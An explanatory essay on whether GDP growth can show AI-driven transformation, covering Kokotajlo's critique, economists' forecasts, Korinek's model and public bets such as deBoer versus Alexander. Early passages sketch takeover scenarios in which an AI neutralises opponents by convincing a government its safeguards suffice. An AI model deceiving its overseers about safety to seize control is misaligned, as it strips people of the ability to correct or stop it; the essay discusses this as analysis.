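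Kokotajlo also imagines a dangerous AI whose makers believe they have made it safe. It might not need to conquer anything, only to support the officials who already think further precautions are unnecessary, which is much easier than reorganising the world's industries. In other scenarios, rival superpowers keep their best AI off the market, or AI-generated persuasion makes people so bad at reasoning together that they can no longer solve the problem.

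He also thinks it may be easier to destroy civilisation than to enrich it. He estimated that dozens of groups could already cause an existential catastrophe but none could accelerate world growth. In a discussion of Christiano's test, Yudkowsky said he mainly expected growth to stay near 5% until AI suddenly killed everyone. In that case, output would never double in a year, and the test would have no result.

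Kokotajlo's historical example is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still growing roughly as it had since ancient times. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850. People outside Europe who judged their future by world output would have noticed the threat very late.

The example is weaker than it first appears because industrial technology contributed to much of the conquest. Britain began conquering India in 1757, and European powers took most of Africa after 1880. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the version of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, added that world population growth had already doubled to about 0.18% a year by 1700. Some acceleration was therefore under way, though nobody alive at the time could have measured it. Kokotajlo himself warned against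 relying heavily on the comparison.

He applies the same criticism to Christiano's test of gradual change. He thinks safety depends on whether smaller failures give warning of large ones, whether many different AI systems and projects exist, whether people take the danger seriously, and how strange the world has become before the point of no return. He describes a case in which all these conditions hold, but products take years to spread, so growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year. Christiano would have to call this sudden, even though people had years of warning.

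In the opposite case, a government and a leading technology company take over the country's main computing centres and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents, perhaps by convincing the government that its safeguards are sufficient. Because the AI costs so much and needs more computers, economic growth speeds up slowly, with output doubling over four years before it doubles in one. This would count as gradual under Christiano's test, although the point of no return passed soon after the AI was built.

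### How far the objection goes

Defenders of growth tests can reply that useful AI should appear before AI that can seize power, because there are many more ways to be useful. Economic growth should then speed up somewhat beforehand, and people would have some warning. Kokotajlo answers that noticeably faster growth might require AI to automate around 30% of human tasks, which could easily include the few needed to take power. The 30% is a guess, but his argument also works with other figures, unless AI acquires the dangerous abilities last.

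A growth test could give earlier warning if it covered the most technologically advanced country instead of the whole world. Kokotajlo agreed with this in the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Growth would probably speed up in one or two countries first, and the world average would hide it for a while. Testing a single country would also make false alarms more likely, since national booms are much more common than global ones.

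The best defence of output as a measure is that people can observe it. Kokotajlo says he prefers a vague definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong one. That is reasonable for deciding which dangers to guard against, but it does not help settle a bet, because two people could disagree for years about whether the point of no return had passed. He makes a strong case that normal growth does not prove we are safe, but that is no reason to stop using growth to test claims that AI will make the world much richer.

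The problem also has a milder version in which no one loses control of AI. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* describes a world in which very capable AI tools exist but governments prevent them from changing industries such as housing and medicine. Growth would stay moderate, so a growth threshold would correctly show that the economy had not been transformed. It would be misleading only if someone used it to judge what the tools could do.

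### What GDP leaves out

Output is also an imperfect measure of how much better off people are, partly because it misses much of the value of free services. If a couple uses a free AI program to write a will instead of paying a lawyer $500, and spends the $500 on a holiday, GDP stays roughly the same, although they now have both the will and the holiday. Korinek and colleagues leave the use of AI for household tasks out of their scenarios, and note that its value lies largely outside GDP.

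New products also make real growth harder to measure. Statisticians have to decide how much of a change in spending is due to prices and how much to better goods, which is difficult when the old good has no close equivalent. Nordhaus estimated in 1996 that a conventional price index would have overstated the price of artificial light by a factor of about a thousand since 1800, because it left out most of the improvement from candles to electric bulbs. Such errors also make the Industrial Revolution look smaller, so they distort a comparison with AI only if statisticians miss more of the gains from AI than from earlier inventions.

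Even when GDP is measured correctly, it can respond weakly to large technical progress. Suppose people buy a fixed basket of goods for $100, half of it for things AI can make cheaper and half for things it cannot. If AI cuts the price of the first half to a tenth, the basket costs $55, and if it cuts the price to a ten-thousandth, the basket still costs slightly more than $50. The further thousandfold price cut makes people only about 10% richer. This weak response may be appropriate, since people with almost free software may still be unable to afford rent, but it would make GDP growth a poor guide to how fast the technology was improving.

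Delays in publishing growth estimates matter more when growth is fast. If world growth is 3%, the economy expands by about 1.5% in the six months before statisticians publish an estimate. If output is doubling every year, it expands by 41% in that time. Christiano's test takes even longer, because nobody can confirm a four-year doubling until the four years are over.

GDP also doesn't measure how income is distributed. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, American output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. For every $100 the country would have produced without AI, it produces $132, but workers' total pay falls from $60 to about $59. Many families might therefore experience the boom mainly as a threat to their jobs.

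### Measures to use alongside output

Forecasters can still use growth despite these problems, because other measures can fill some of the gaps. Energy use is a good check on physical change. A world that builds vast numbers of robots and factories will probably need much more energy, and companies cannot raise energy use by moving assets between countries in their accounts. World energy use has recently grown by between 1% and 2% a year, so growth of 10% a year would be easy to see. But efficient machines could raise output without using much more energy, and data centres could use a great deal before producing anything valuable.

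The labour share would show whether a boom was reaching workers as pay, but a measure of taxes and benefits is also needed to show what households receive.

Economists estimate the value of free services by asking people how much money they would want to give one up. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson used this method to estimate that generative AI gave American consumers benefits worth $97 billion in 2024. That was about 0.3% of GDP, which is large for such a new product but far too small to count as a transformation that GDP fails to capture. The answers depend on how people imagine life without the service, so researchers would need to ask the same question about older inventions, such as running water, before comparing generative AI with them.

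Kokotajlo thinks the market value of the leading AI projects is a much better early warning sign than gross world product. Share prices change within minutes and reflect what investors expect, so they could rise years before output does, though a bubble could also raise them. Revenue from AI is less easily inflated by optimism, and those who expect gradual change think it would reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before explosive growth began. A secret government project would not show up in either measure.

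Even with these additions, forecasters should keep growth and social change separate. The table gives a past example and a possible AI version of each combination, where high growth means at least 10% a year. Forecasters who used only a growth threshold would count both cases in the top row as transformations and miss the conquest of Mexico.

| | Deep social change | Shallow social change |
|---|---|---|
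| **High growth** | China from 1978 to 2010. Output grew by about 10% a year, and hundreds of millions of people moved from villages to cities. With AI, machines might take over most jobs while output doubled every three years. | Ireland in 2015. GDP grew by about 25%, mainly because multinational companies moved assets there. With AI, a surge in data-centre construction might raise output while most households lived as before. |
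| **Low growth** | The Spanish conquest of Mexico. World output grew no faster, but the Aztec empire fell and Spain ruled its people for three centuries. With AI, a small group might use it to take over a government before most businesses had adopted it. | Japan in the 2010s. Output grew by about 1% a year, and most people lived and worked much as they had before. With AI, people might use it to draft emails and choose films but keep the same jobs and institutions. |

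## Why powerful AI need not mean a transformed economy

Even an AI that could do most jobs might not bring growth anywhere near 30% a year. Firms might take decades to use it, and the work it could not do might hold back everything else. Two studies from 2026 estimate how much capable AI would raise American growth, and their headline figures differ mostly for reasons other than how powerful the AI is. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 in a scenario where AI surpasses people at most tasks. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030.

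### What the economists expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers to correct for this made little difference.

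Respondents considered three levels of capability that AI might reach by the end of 2030. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

| Scenario | Research | Freelance software work | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student. | AI can do half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day. | They unload dishwashers in some homes. | 39% |
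| Moderate | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells. | AI can do almost all jobs that take five days. | They wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis drive anywhere people can. | 47% |
| Rapid | AI finishes years of research in months or even days. | AI surpasses every freelance engineer. | They can help in any home or factory. | 14% |

These scenarios describe what AI can do, not how much people use it. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay its use. Everyone answered before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the 14% probability for the rapid scenario may now be too low. The forecasts for each scenario should be less out of date, because they assume a given level of AI capability.

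The table shows median forecasts for 2050. The overall forecast is what economists expected without assuming any scenario.

| Measure | Recent level | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid scenario | AI experts, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Labour-force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
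| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

In the slow scenario, the median economist expected growth of 2% a year, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Going from slow to rapid AI progress therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points. Over a few decades, that adds up to a lot of money, but the United States has seen changes this large before. Karger and colleagues note that the last decade in which growth averaged more than 3.5% was 1992 to 2001, and that the richest tenth last owned 80% of the country's wealth in 1939.

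The estimate of 10 million lost jobs comes from a similar comparison. Economists expected participation of 55.0% in the rapid scenario and 59.2% in the slow one. The difference of 4.2 points, applied to about 270 million adults, is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues rounded down. Most of these people would not be counted in the unemployment rate. The median economist expected that rate to be only 6% in the rapid scenario, although AI experts expected 8%.

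Economists were much less certain than the median forecasts suggest. The median economist's 80% range for annual growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario ran from 1% to 7%. An economy doubles in about ten years at 7% growth and about 70 years at 1%.

### How much of the disagreement is about economics

The finding that experts disagree mainly about economic effects is based on a breakdown of the variance in their forecasts. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary in which differences between scenarios account for only 5.2% of that variance. On that figure, knowing which scenario would come true would remove about a twentieth of the total uncertainty.

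This calculation probably understates how much people disagree about AI itself. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but the forecasts run to 2050. Two economists who both assume the rapid scenario may expect very different AI by 2050, and the calculation would count that as a disagreement about economics. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one economist may imagine a system that barely fits the description while another imagines a far more capable one. Karger and colleagues also had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, because they had asked for full ranges only for the overall and rapid forecasts.

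Still, the written answers support the main finding. Economists most often explained their growth forecasts by saying that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars and climate change. A few worried that rapid progress itself could reduce output by causing unrest or leading many people to stop working.

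An ageing population slows growth with or without AI, so it helps explain why growth is low in every scenario but not why rapid progress adds only 1.5 points. Slow adoption could explain the small gain. People used generative AI in about 3% of working hours in 2024, and economists expected that share to reach only 24% in 2030 and 62% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. In that scenario, AI could already outperform all software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers by 2030.

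Respondents with the highest growth forecasts wrote more about science. They expected AI to make discoveries valuable enough to outweigh the demographic and political obstacles. Karger and colleagues report that some of them also doubted whether American GDP would still mean much if, for instance, the economy had expanded into space.

### Why adoption can take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate several stages that people often treat as one: researchers invent better methods, companies turn them into products, people start to use those products, and organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. Faster invention does not necessarily speed up the later stages, which depend on how fast people and institutions can change.

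One example is a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed about two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Fixing a problem like this takes experience with real patients, and hospitals cannot gain that experience quickly without putting patients at risk.

Electric factories show a different kind of delay. Owners who replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of production, which required new buildings and new skills.

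Slow adoption can turn a large gain in output into modest annual growth. Suppose AI would raise a country's output by 50% once everyone had learned to use it well. If learning took five years, AI would add about 8.4 percentage points to annual growth. If it took thirty years, AI would add about 1.4 points, close to what the economists expected from rapid AI progress.

The best reply is that AI may speed up its own adoption. An AI system could write the software that connects it to a company's records and then train the staff to use it, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign a factory. An AI that operates a computer through the same interface as an office worker also needs little new equipment. If established firms are slow to change, new firms built around AI could take their customers.

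This reply is strongest for office work that people already do on computers, and weaker where something other than a shortage of skilled labour causes the delay. If a regulator wants to know whether patients are healthier after two years, the trial must run for two years, even if an AI can write the report quickly. A commenter on Karger and colleagues' own summary argued that fleets of robots would eliminate the need for buildings, shifts and layers of management designed around people. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect eventually, but firms would first have to build the new warehouses and factories.

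### How bottlenecks limit growth

Even if every firm used AI at once, the tasks AI could not do would limit economic output. How much they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can replace one kind of work with another. An elasticity of 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use, means that if the price of one task doubles relative to another, people use only about 30% less of it relative to the other, so they spend a larger share of their money on the task whose price rose.

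Imagine an economy that has 100 workers, no machines, and two equally important kinds of work, office work and physical work. If *a* is the amount of office work and *b* the amount of physical work, an elasticity of 0.5 gives

output = 4 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*).

At first, 50 workers do office work, 50 do physical work, and output is 100. Then AI makes office work free and unlimited, so 1/*a* falls to zero. With 50 people still doing physical work, output doubles to 200. The 50 former office workers can now do physical work too, which doubles output again, to 400.

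Making a share *s* of tasks costless multiplies output by 1/(1 − *s*)², as long as displaced workers can move freely to the remaining tasks.

| Share of tasks that become costless | Output, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 |
| 30% | 2 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 62% | 7 |
| 90% | 100 |

A fourfold rise in output would be enormous, but it would happen only once. If it took ten years, it would add about 15% a year to growth, which would then return to its old rate. Better office AI would not raise output further, because office work would already be free. Most of the gain comes before the AI is anywhere near free. Output rises 2.3-fold if AI makes office work ten times as productive, 3.3-fold if it makes it a hundred times as productive, and slightly less than fourfold even at a million times.

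The size of the bottleneck depends on the elasticity, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If they cannot replace each other at all, making half of the tasks costless only doubles output. At an elasticity of 0.75, it multiplies output by 16, and at 1 or above, the increase has no limit. Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates of the elasticity range from below 1 to above 1, so economists have not settled its value.

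The argument also depends on AI never learning to do the remaining tasks. If robots took over half of the remaining work every decade, output would quadruple every decade, growing about 15% a year for as long as this continued. Cognitive jobs, such as management, sales and office work, account for about 62% of American employment. Making all of that work costless would multiply output by 7 in this simple economy, and making half of the remaining work costless too would multiply it by 28. Progress in robotics could therefore matter more than further progress in software once AI can do most office work. But robots are not free, and the supply of machines, energy and materials would also limit output.

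### From tasks to GDP, wages and unemployment

Korinek and colleagues include both slow adoption and bottlenecks in their model of the American economy up to 2030. Their substantial scenario, the middle of three, shows how it works:

1. AI can help with 30% of the economy's work, and people use it for 40% of that, so it is involved in 12% of all work. Korinek and colleagues estimate that both figures were much lower in mid-2026, at 14% and 10%, which means AI was involved in about 1.4% of work.
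2. AI makes that work about 57% more productive. Because labour accounts for only 60% of the economy's costs, total factor productivity rises by about 3%.
3. In three quarters of cases, AI does the task alone. Firms need computers and other equipment for this, so the country has 14% more capital than it would without AI. The extra capital raises output by roughly another 5%, and GDP ends up 8.3% higher.
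4. When AI takes over a task, the money that paid a worker goes to whoever owns the equipment. For every four tasks that AI takes over, people get one new task. The average wage rises by 2.1%, much less than GDP.
5. Demand for cognitive workers falls, but their wages are slow to adjust, so firms lay some of them off. They have to look for jobs such as nursing assistant or electrician, for which they lack the skills, and unemployment rises from 3.8% to 4.6%.

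The other two scenarios change the inputs. The table compares results at the start of 2030 with those of an economy without AI that grows by 2% a year.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's tasks that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
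| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **GDP compared with no AI** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| **GDP growth over the final year** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +34% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

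In the extreme scenario, electricians and care workers earn a third more than they would without AI, because people in a richer country buy more of their work and AI cannot do it. Cognitive workers as a group lose 31% of their pay through lower wages and fewer jobs. The country gains almost three times as much as they lose, so it could afford to compensate them. Korinek and colleagues estimate that compensation would cost about 9% of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined.

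How workers fare depends largely on how quickly cognitive wages adjust and how easily firms can get capital, both of which are uncertain. If cognitive wages adjusted immediately, they would fall by 42% in the extreme scenario, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If they hardly adjusted, they would end up slightly higher than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If firms could get as much capital as they wanted at today's cost, the average wage would rise by 30%. If capital were much harder to get than Korinek and colleagues assume, the average wage would fall by 9%, because most of the gain would go to the owners of scarce machines.

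The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It also leaves out financial crises, catastrophes and the possibility that job losses reduce spending and so cause more job losses. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Anthropic sells AI, but the paper states that its conclusions are the authors' own.

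### What the public's answers imply

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. They then put each person's answers into the model, rather than asking for growth forecasts.

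The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals by 2030 at six of eight tasks, which ranged from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also expected people to use AI for only 40% of the work it could do. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI. But the middle half of the results ran from 3% to 19%, and about 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time, even on tasks that suited it.

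When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public about growth directly, the median forecast was 2.4% a year from 2025 to 2029. The answers in the later survey imply a much higher average of about 3.7% over the same period. Some of the difference may reflect AI progress between the two surveys. But people may also expect a lot from AI without working out how it would affect GDP, or they may expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

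### Why "rapid" and "extreme" are different scenarios

The survey's rapid scenario assumes more capable AI than the model's extreme scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all work, and there are no new robots to help with the rest. But the extreme scenario assumes that firms use AI widely and let it do most of its tasks alone, while survey respondents had to judge for themselves how much firms would use AI in the rapid scenario.

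The headline figures also cover different periods. The 15.4% in the extreme scenario is growth in the last year before 2030, after several years of acceleration. The economists' forecast of 3.3% for the rapid scenario is an average over the five years from the start of 2025, and AI had little effect on growth in the first of those years. Growth in the extreme scenario averages about 7.9% over the same five years.

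The next table uses Korinek and colleagues' equations to estimate how much the other assumptions matter. It treats the economists' 24% of working hours as if AI were involved in 24% of all work. This is only a rough match, because a worker who uses AI for an hour may still do most of that hour's work.

| | Average growth per year, 2025 to 2029 |
|---|---|
| Extreme scenario | 7.9% |
| The same, but AI is involved in 24% of work instead of 30% | about 6.7% |
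| The same, but with the modest scenario's productivity gain, automation and new tasks | about 4% |
| Economists' forecast for the rapid scenario | 3.3% |

About 60% of the original gap between 15.4% and 3.3% therefore comes from comparing one year with a five-year average. Lower use of AI accounts for about another 10%. Most of the rest comes from assuming that AI saves less time on each task and leaves more of the work to people. The difference in capability explains none of the gap, because the rapid scenario has more capable AI but lower growth.

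Economists given the "rapid" scenario could reasonably have assumed that firms would get only modest gains from AI by 2030. The scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecast stops at the start of that year, so firms would have had no time to use the most advanced systems. The forecasts for 2050 avoid this problem, but the model does not run that far.

The later forecasts could also miss a boom because Karger and colleagues asked about growth from 2025 to 2029 and from 2045 to 2049, but not about the fifteen years between. If AI made half of all tasks costless between 2032 and 2042, output could quadruple and growth could be back to normal by 2045. An economist who expected this could still have answered 3.5% for 2050. Probably few of them expected it, given how many wrote about slow adoption, but we can't rule it out from their growth forecasts alone.

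## Bets and forecasting questions about transformation

A bet forces two people to agree in advance on what would show that one of them was wrong. In February 2026 Freddie deBoer, the essayist who had complained that nobody could check predictions about runaway AI, offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander that the American economy would still be "normal" three years later. The stake was $5,000, according to Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026). Alexander was a natural opponent because he had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years.

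### What deBoer counted as normal

DeBoer chose economic indicators because people already measure them. In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes deBoer's complaint that terms such as AGI and "the Singularity" have no scientific definition and "let people move the goalposts endlessly". DeBoer argued that if AI were about to revolutionise everything, the economic data should show widespread job losses, a jump in productivity, collapsing pay for knowledge workers or extreme concentrations of wealth.

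DeBoer would win only if all 17 of his conditions held on 14 February 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists them in full. Manifold is a website where people trade on forecasts with play money, and a forecast's price serves as an estimate of its probability. The table shows what would break each condition and make deBoer lose. For limits on change over the three years, the middle column gives the steady yearly rate that would reach the limit. The odds come from Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*.

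| DeBoer loses if | Yearly rate | Chance that he is right on this point, 19 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment is above 18% | | 89% |
| Labour-force participation at ages 25 to 54 is below 68% | | 87% |
| Any occupational category has lost half its jobs | −20.6% | 71% |
| Real GDP is up by more than 35% or down by more than 30% | +10.5% or −11.2% | 86% |
| Output per hour has risen by more than 20%, or by more than 8% in any one year | +6.3% | 78% |
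| The S&P 500 share index is up by more than 225% or down by more than 60% | +48% or −26% | 87% |
| Inflation has averaged more than 18% or less than −2% | | 89% |
| The median profit margin of the 500 largest companies is outside 2% to 35% | | 88% |
| Five companies make up more than 65% of the S&P 500's value | | 91% |
| Professional and business services have lost more than 35% of their jobs | −13.4% | 87% |
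| Software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers together have lost more than 45% of their jobs | −18.1% | 85% |
| Real median pay in computing and mathematical jobs is down by more than 60% | −26% | 92% |
| Graduates earn less than 30% more than people who only finished high school | | 87% |
| The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (equal incomes) to 1, is 0.60 or higher | | 92% |
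| The top 1% receive 35% of income or more | | 85% |
| The top 0.1% own 30% of wealth or more | | 87% |
| Median household income has fallen by more than 40% relative to the mean | −15.7% | 89% |

Most of these limits are very wide. GDP growth of 10.5% a year would match China's during its long boom. The upper limit on GDP also hardly matters, because productivity would almost always exceed its own limit first. With a 20% rise in output per hour, GDP could rise by 35% only if people also worked 12.5% more hours, and few people expect AI to make Americans work more.

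The productivity limit also leaves deBoer a wide margin. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview, puts productivity growth at 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the past decade's average of 1.4%. If growth doubled again, to 5.4%, output per hour would rise by 17% in three years and deBoer would still win. That growth rate would meet the lower end of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's threshold for transformative AI.

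An economy could go through an upheaval and still pass all 17 of deBoer's tests for a normal economy. Unemployment could rise to 17%, the worst rate since the Great Depression, while professional and business services lose a third of their jobs and share prices triple. Output per hour could rise by 19%, but GDP by only about 3% because so many people would be out of work. One commenter on Manifold refused to bet for this reason. Results just inside the limits would be unprecedented and would support Alexander's view of AI, but deBoer would still win the bet.

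### How he could lose without AI

DeBoer could also lose for reasons unrelated to AI. His weakest condition is the one about occupations, because he named the Bureau of Labor Statistics as the source but did not say how finely to divide the categories. The bureau sorts civilian jobs into 22 major groups, such as healthcare support, and into more than 800 detailed occupations, such as interpreters and translators. If every category had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of halving within three years, the chance that at least one halved would be about 2% for the major groups and 55% for the detailed occupations.

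Kling warned deBoer that he could lose the bet because some tiny job category went from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. In *zeshen's Shortform* on LessWrong, zeshen took deBoer's side on every condition except the one about job categories, making that exception for the same reason.

Statisticians can also move jobs from one category to another. A commenter on Manifold pointed out that the bureau had expected healthcare support to grow by 23% from 2014 to 2024, but it grew by 88%. Much of the difference arose because the government moved personal care aides into that group. A similar change could halve recorded employment in another category even if everybody kept the same job.

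A pandemic or a war could break several limits at once. Unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. In what is evidently his own comment under Kling's post, deBoer gives this as one reason for setting the limit as high as 18%, and writes that he found it difficult to choose thresholds that a disaster unrelated to AI would not break. He was right about the difficulty, but widening the limits is a poor solution, because a limit high enough to hold through a pandemic could also hold if AI eliminated millions of jobs.

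Other problems concern timing and data. Most of the conditions apply only on the final day, so a temporary spike in unemployment in 2027 might not affect the result. In 2020 unemployment fell from almost 15% to below 7% within six months. Nobody will know the result on 14 February 2029, because the first estimate of GDP for that quarter is not due until late April, and figures on household incomes take longer. DeBoer also did not name a source for the income share of the top 1%, and economists' estimates of it differ by several percentage points.

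### Alexander's reply

Alexander turned down the three-year bet but said he was willing to make the same bet for 2036. In the reply, which Precariat Musings quotes, he said his median date for AGI was the early 2030s and that effects this large might take a few more years.

DeBoer saw this as an evasion. According to TBPN Digest, he accused AI enthusiasts of making extravagant claims and then retreating to longer timescales when challenged. The charge is unfair to Alexander, who pointed out in *My AI Opinions* in June 2026 that he had already given later dates than those in *AI 2027* when it came out.

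The wager tests some executives' forecasts better than others. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. A normal economy in 2029 would be strong evidence against that forecast, but weaker evidence against Amodei's. DeBoer understood Amodei to be predicting that half of all jobs would vanish within a couple of years, but Amodei's best-known forecast, from May 2025, was that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. If unemployment reached 15%, Amodei would be right and deBoer would still win on the wager's unemployment condition.

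The 2029 date would do little to test Alexander's own view, which he sets out in his June essay. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also expects a "diffusion gap" between that point and when AI actually does half of those jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than 3 years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than 10.

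If those estimates are independent, the chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and then spreads in under three years is about 6%. Even then, the change might not be visible until 2030. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, and GDP starts growing much faster around the same time.

So if deBoer won, neutral observers should hardly change their minds. Suppose Alexander gives a normal economy in 2029 a 94% chance and deBoer gives it 99%. If the economy is normal, someone who had found them equally credible should then favour deBoer by only 51% to 49%. An abnormal economy would be much more informative if AI had caused it.

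A ten-year bet would test Alexander better, but not with the same limits. DeBoer would probably lose to ordinary economic growth, because GDP grows by 35% in ten years at about 3% a year, and output per hour grows by 20% at 1.8% a year, which is slower than the American average since the Second World War. If the limits instead kept their yearly rates, GDP could rise 2.7-fold and output per hour by 84% before he lost. "The same bet" could mean either version, and the two would probably have different winners.

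### What the odds mean

On 18 February 2026, traders on Manifold gave deBoer a 60% chance of being right about all 17 conditions, and five days later the figure was 61%. Kling also estimated about 60%, leaving aside his worry about small occupations. But he expected many or all of the limits to break within six or eight years, and did not share deBoer's scepticism.

Much of the 40% chance that the economy stops being normal within three years may come from the badly worded condition about occupations. The chance that all the conditions hold cannot be higher than the chance that any one of them does, and in April traders gave this one only 71%. If the odds on the whole set had not moved much since February, uncertainty about a single occupation could account for almost three quarters of the doubt about deBoer's chances.

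Multiplying the odds of the 17 conditions gives a combined chance of about 8%, but that calculation is valid only if the conditions are independent. Traders put the combined chance far higher because they expect the conditions to hold or fail together. For example, an economy that avoids mass unemployment will probably also avoid a collapse in household incomes.

Some of the individual odds are hard to believe. A 92% chance that programmers' real pay does not fall by 60% implies an 8% chance that it does, within three years. A trader who thinks the true chance is 1% can buy at 92 and expect to collect 100, but that is a gain of less than 9% in play money after almost three years. Few people make such trades, so the odds of unlikely long-term events tend to stay too high. Manifold's odds are more useful for showing which conditions traders think are most likely to fail than for estimating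 the chance of an economic upheaval.

### Feast or famine

Holden Karnofsky, whose definition of transformative AI refers to the Industrial Revolution, made a longer and simpler bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, who expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity and the internet did. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if real gross world product in any year through 2044 is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. They will adjust the payment for inflation.

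The world economy would have to grow by 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years, or shrink by 3.4% a year to halve. It would reach only 1.8 times its 2024 size at the recent growth rate of about 3%, and 2.6 times at the pace of the post-war boom. Karnofsky believes that his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period in history, so ordinary growth or recessions should not be enough for it to win.

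Karnofsky risks $1,000 to win $5,000, so the bet is worth taking if he thinks his chance of winning is above one in six. Caplan should accept if he thinks Karnofsky's chance is lower than that. Karnofsky can therefore bet on a fourfold rise or a collapse even if he thinks he will probably lose.

Catastrophe counts as a win for Karnofsky because he expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad. If the bet covered only fast growth, the person who expected little to change would win after a disaster. But the terms do not require AI to be the cause. If a nuclear war halved world output in 2035, Karnofsky would win, although his summary of the bet says things will get extremely crazy "due to AI".

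He also might not be paid, because the financial stakes lapse if either man dies or becomes incapacitated, although a backup judge will still name a winner. Bets on disaster generally have this problem. Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided it in 2017 by having Caplan pay Yudkowsky $100 upfront. Yudkowsky must return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030.

The most unusual term makes Caplan the judge of his own bet. Karnofsky wanted the result to depend on what the world actually produces, not only on official statistics. He imagined AI systems building enormous amounts in space for their own purposes. It's possible that no country would count that output, but Caplan has promised to include it. A named judge can handle situations nobody foresaw when writing the rules, which matters more over 20 years than over three.

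Outsiders cannot be sure how Caplan will rule. He has a financial interest in saying that output did not reach the threshold, and a public reputation for winning bets to protect. But the word "plausible" favors Karnofsky, who wins if fourfold growth is plausible, even if the official figure is somewhat lower. Karnofsky evidently trusts Caplan, but two strangers would need a neutral judge, and a forecasting website with thousands of users would need one even more.

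Both sides also have to accept a sharp cut-off. A commenter joked that output might reach 3.99 times its 2024 level, referring to Caplan's earlier bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020. Caplan won that bet by a month, as Britain left on 31 January 2020.

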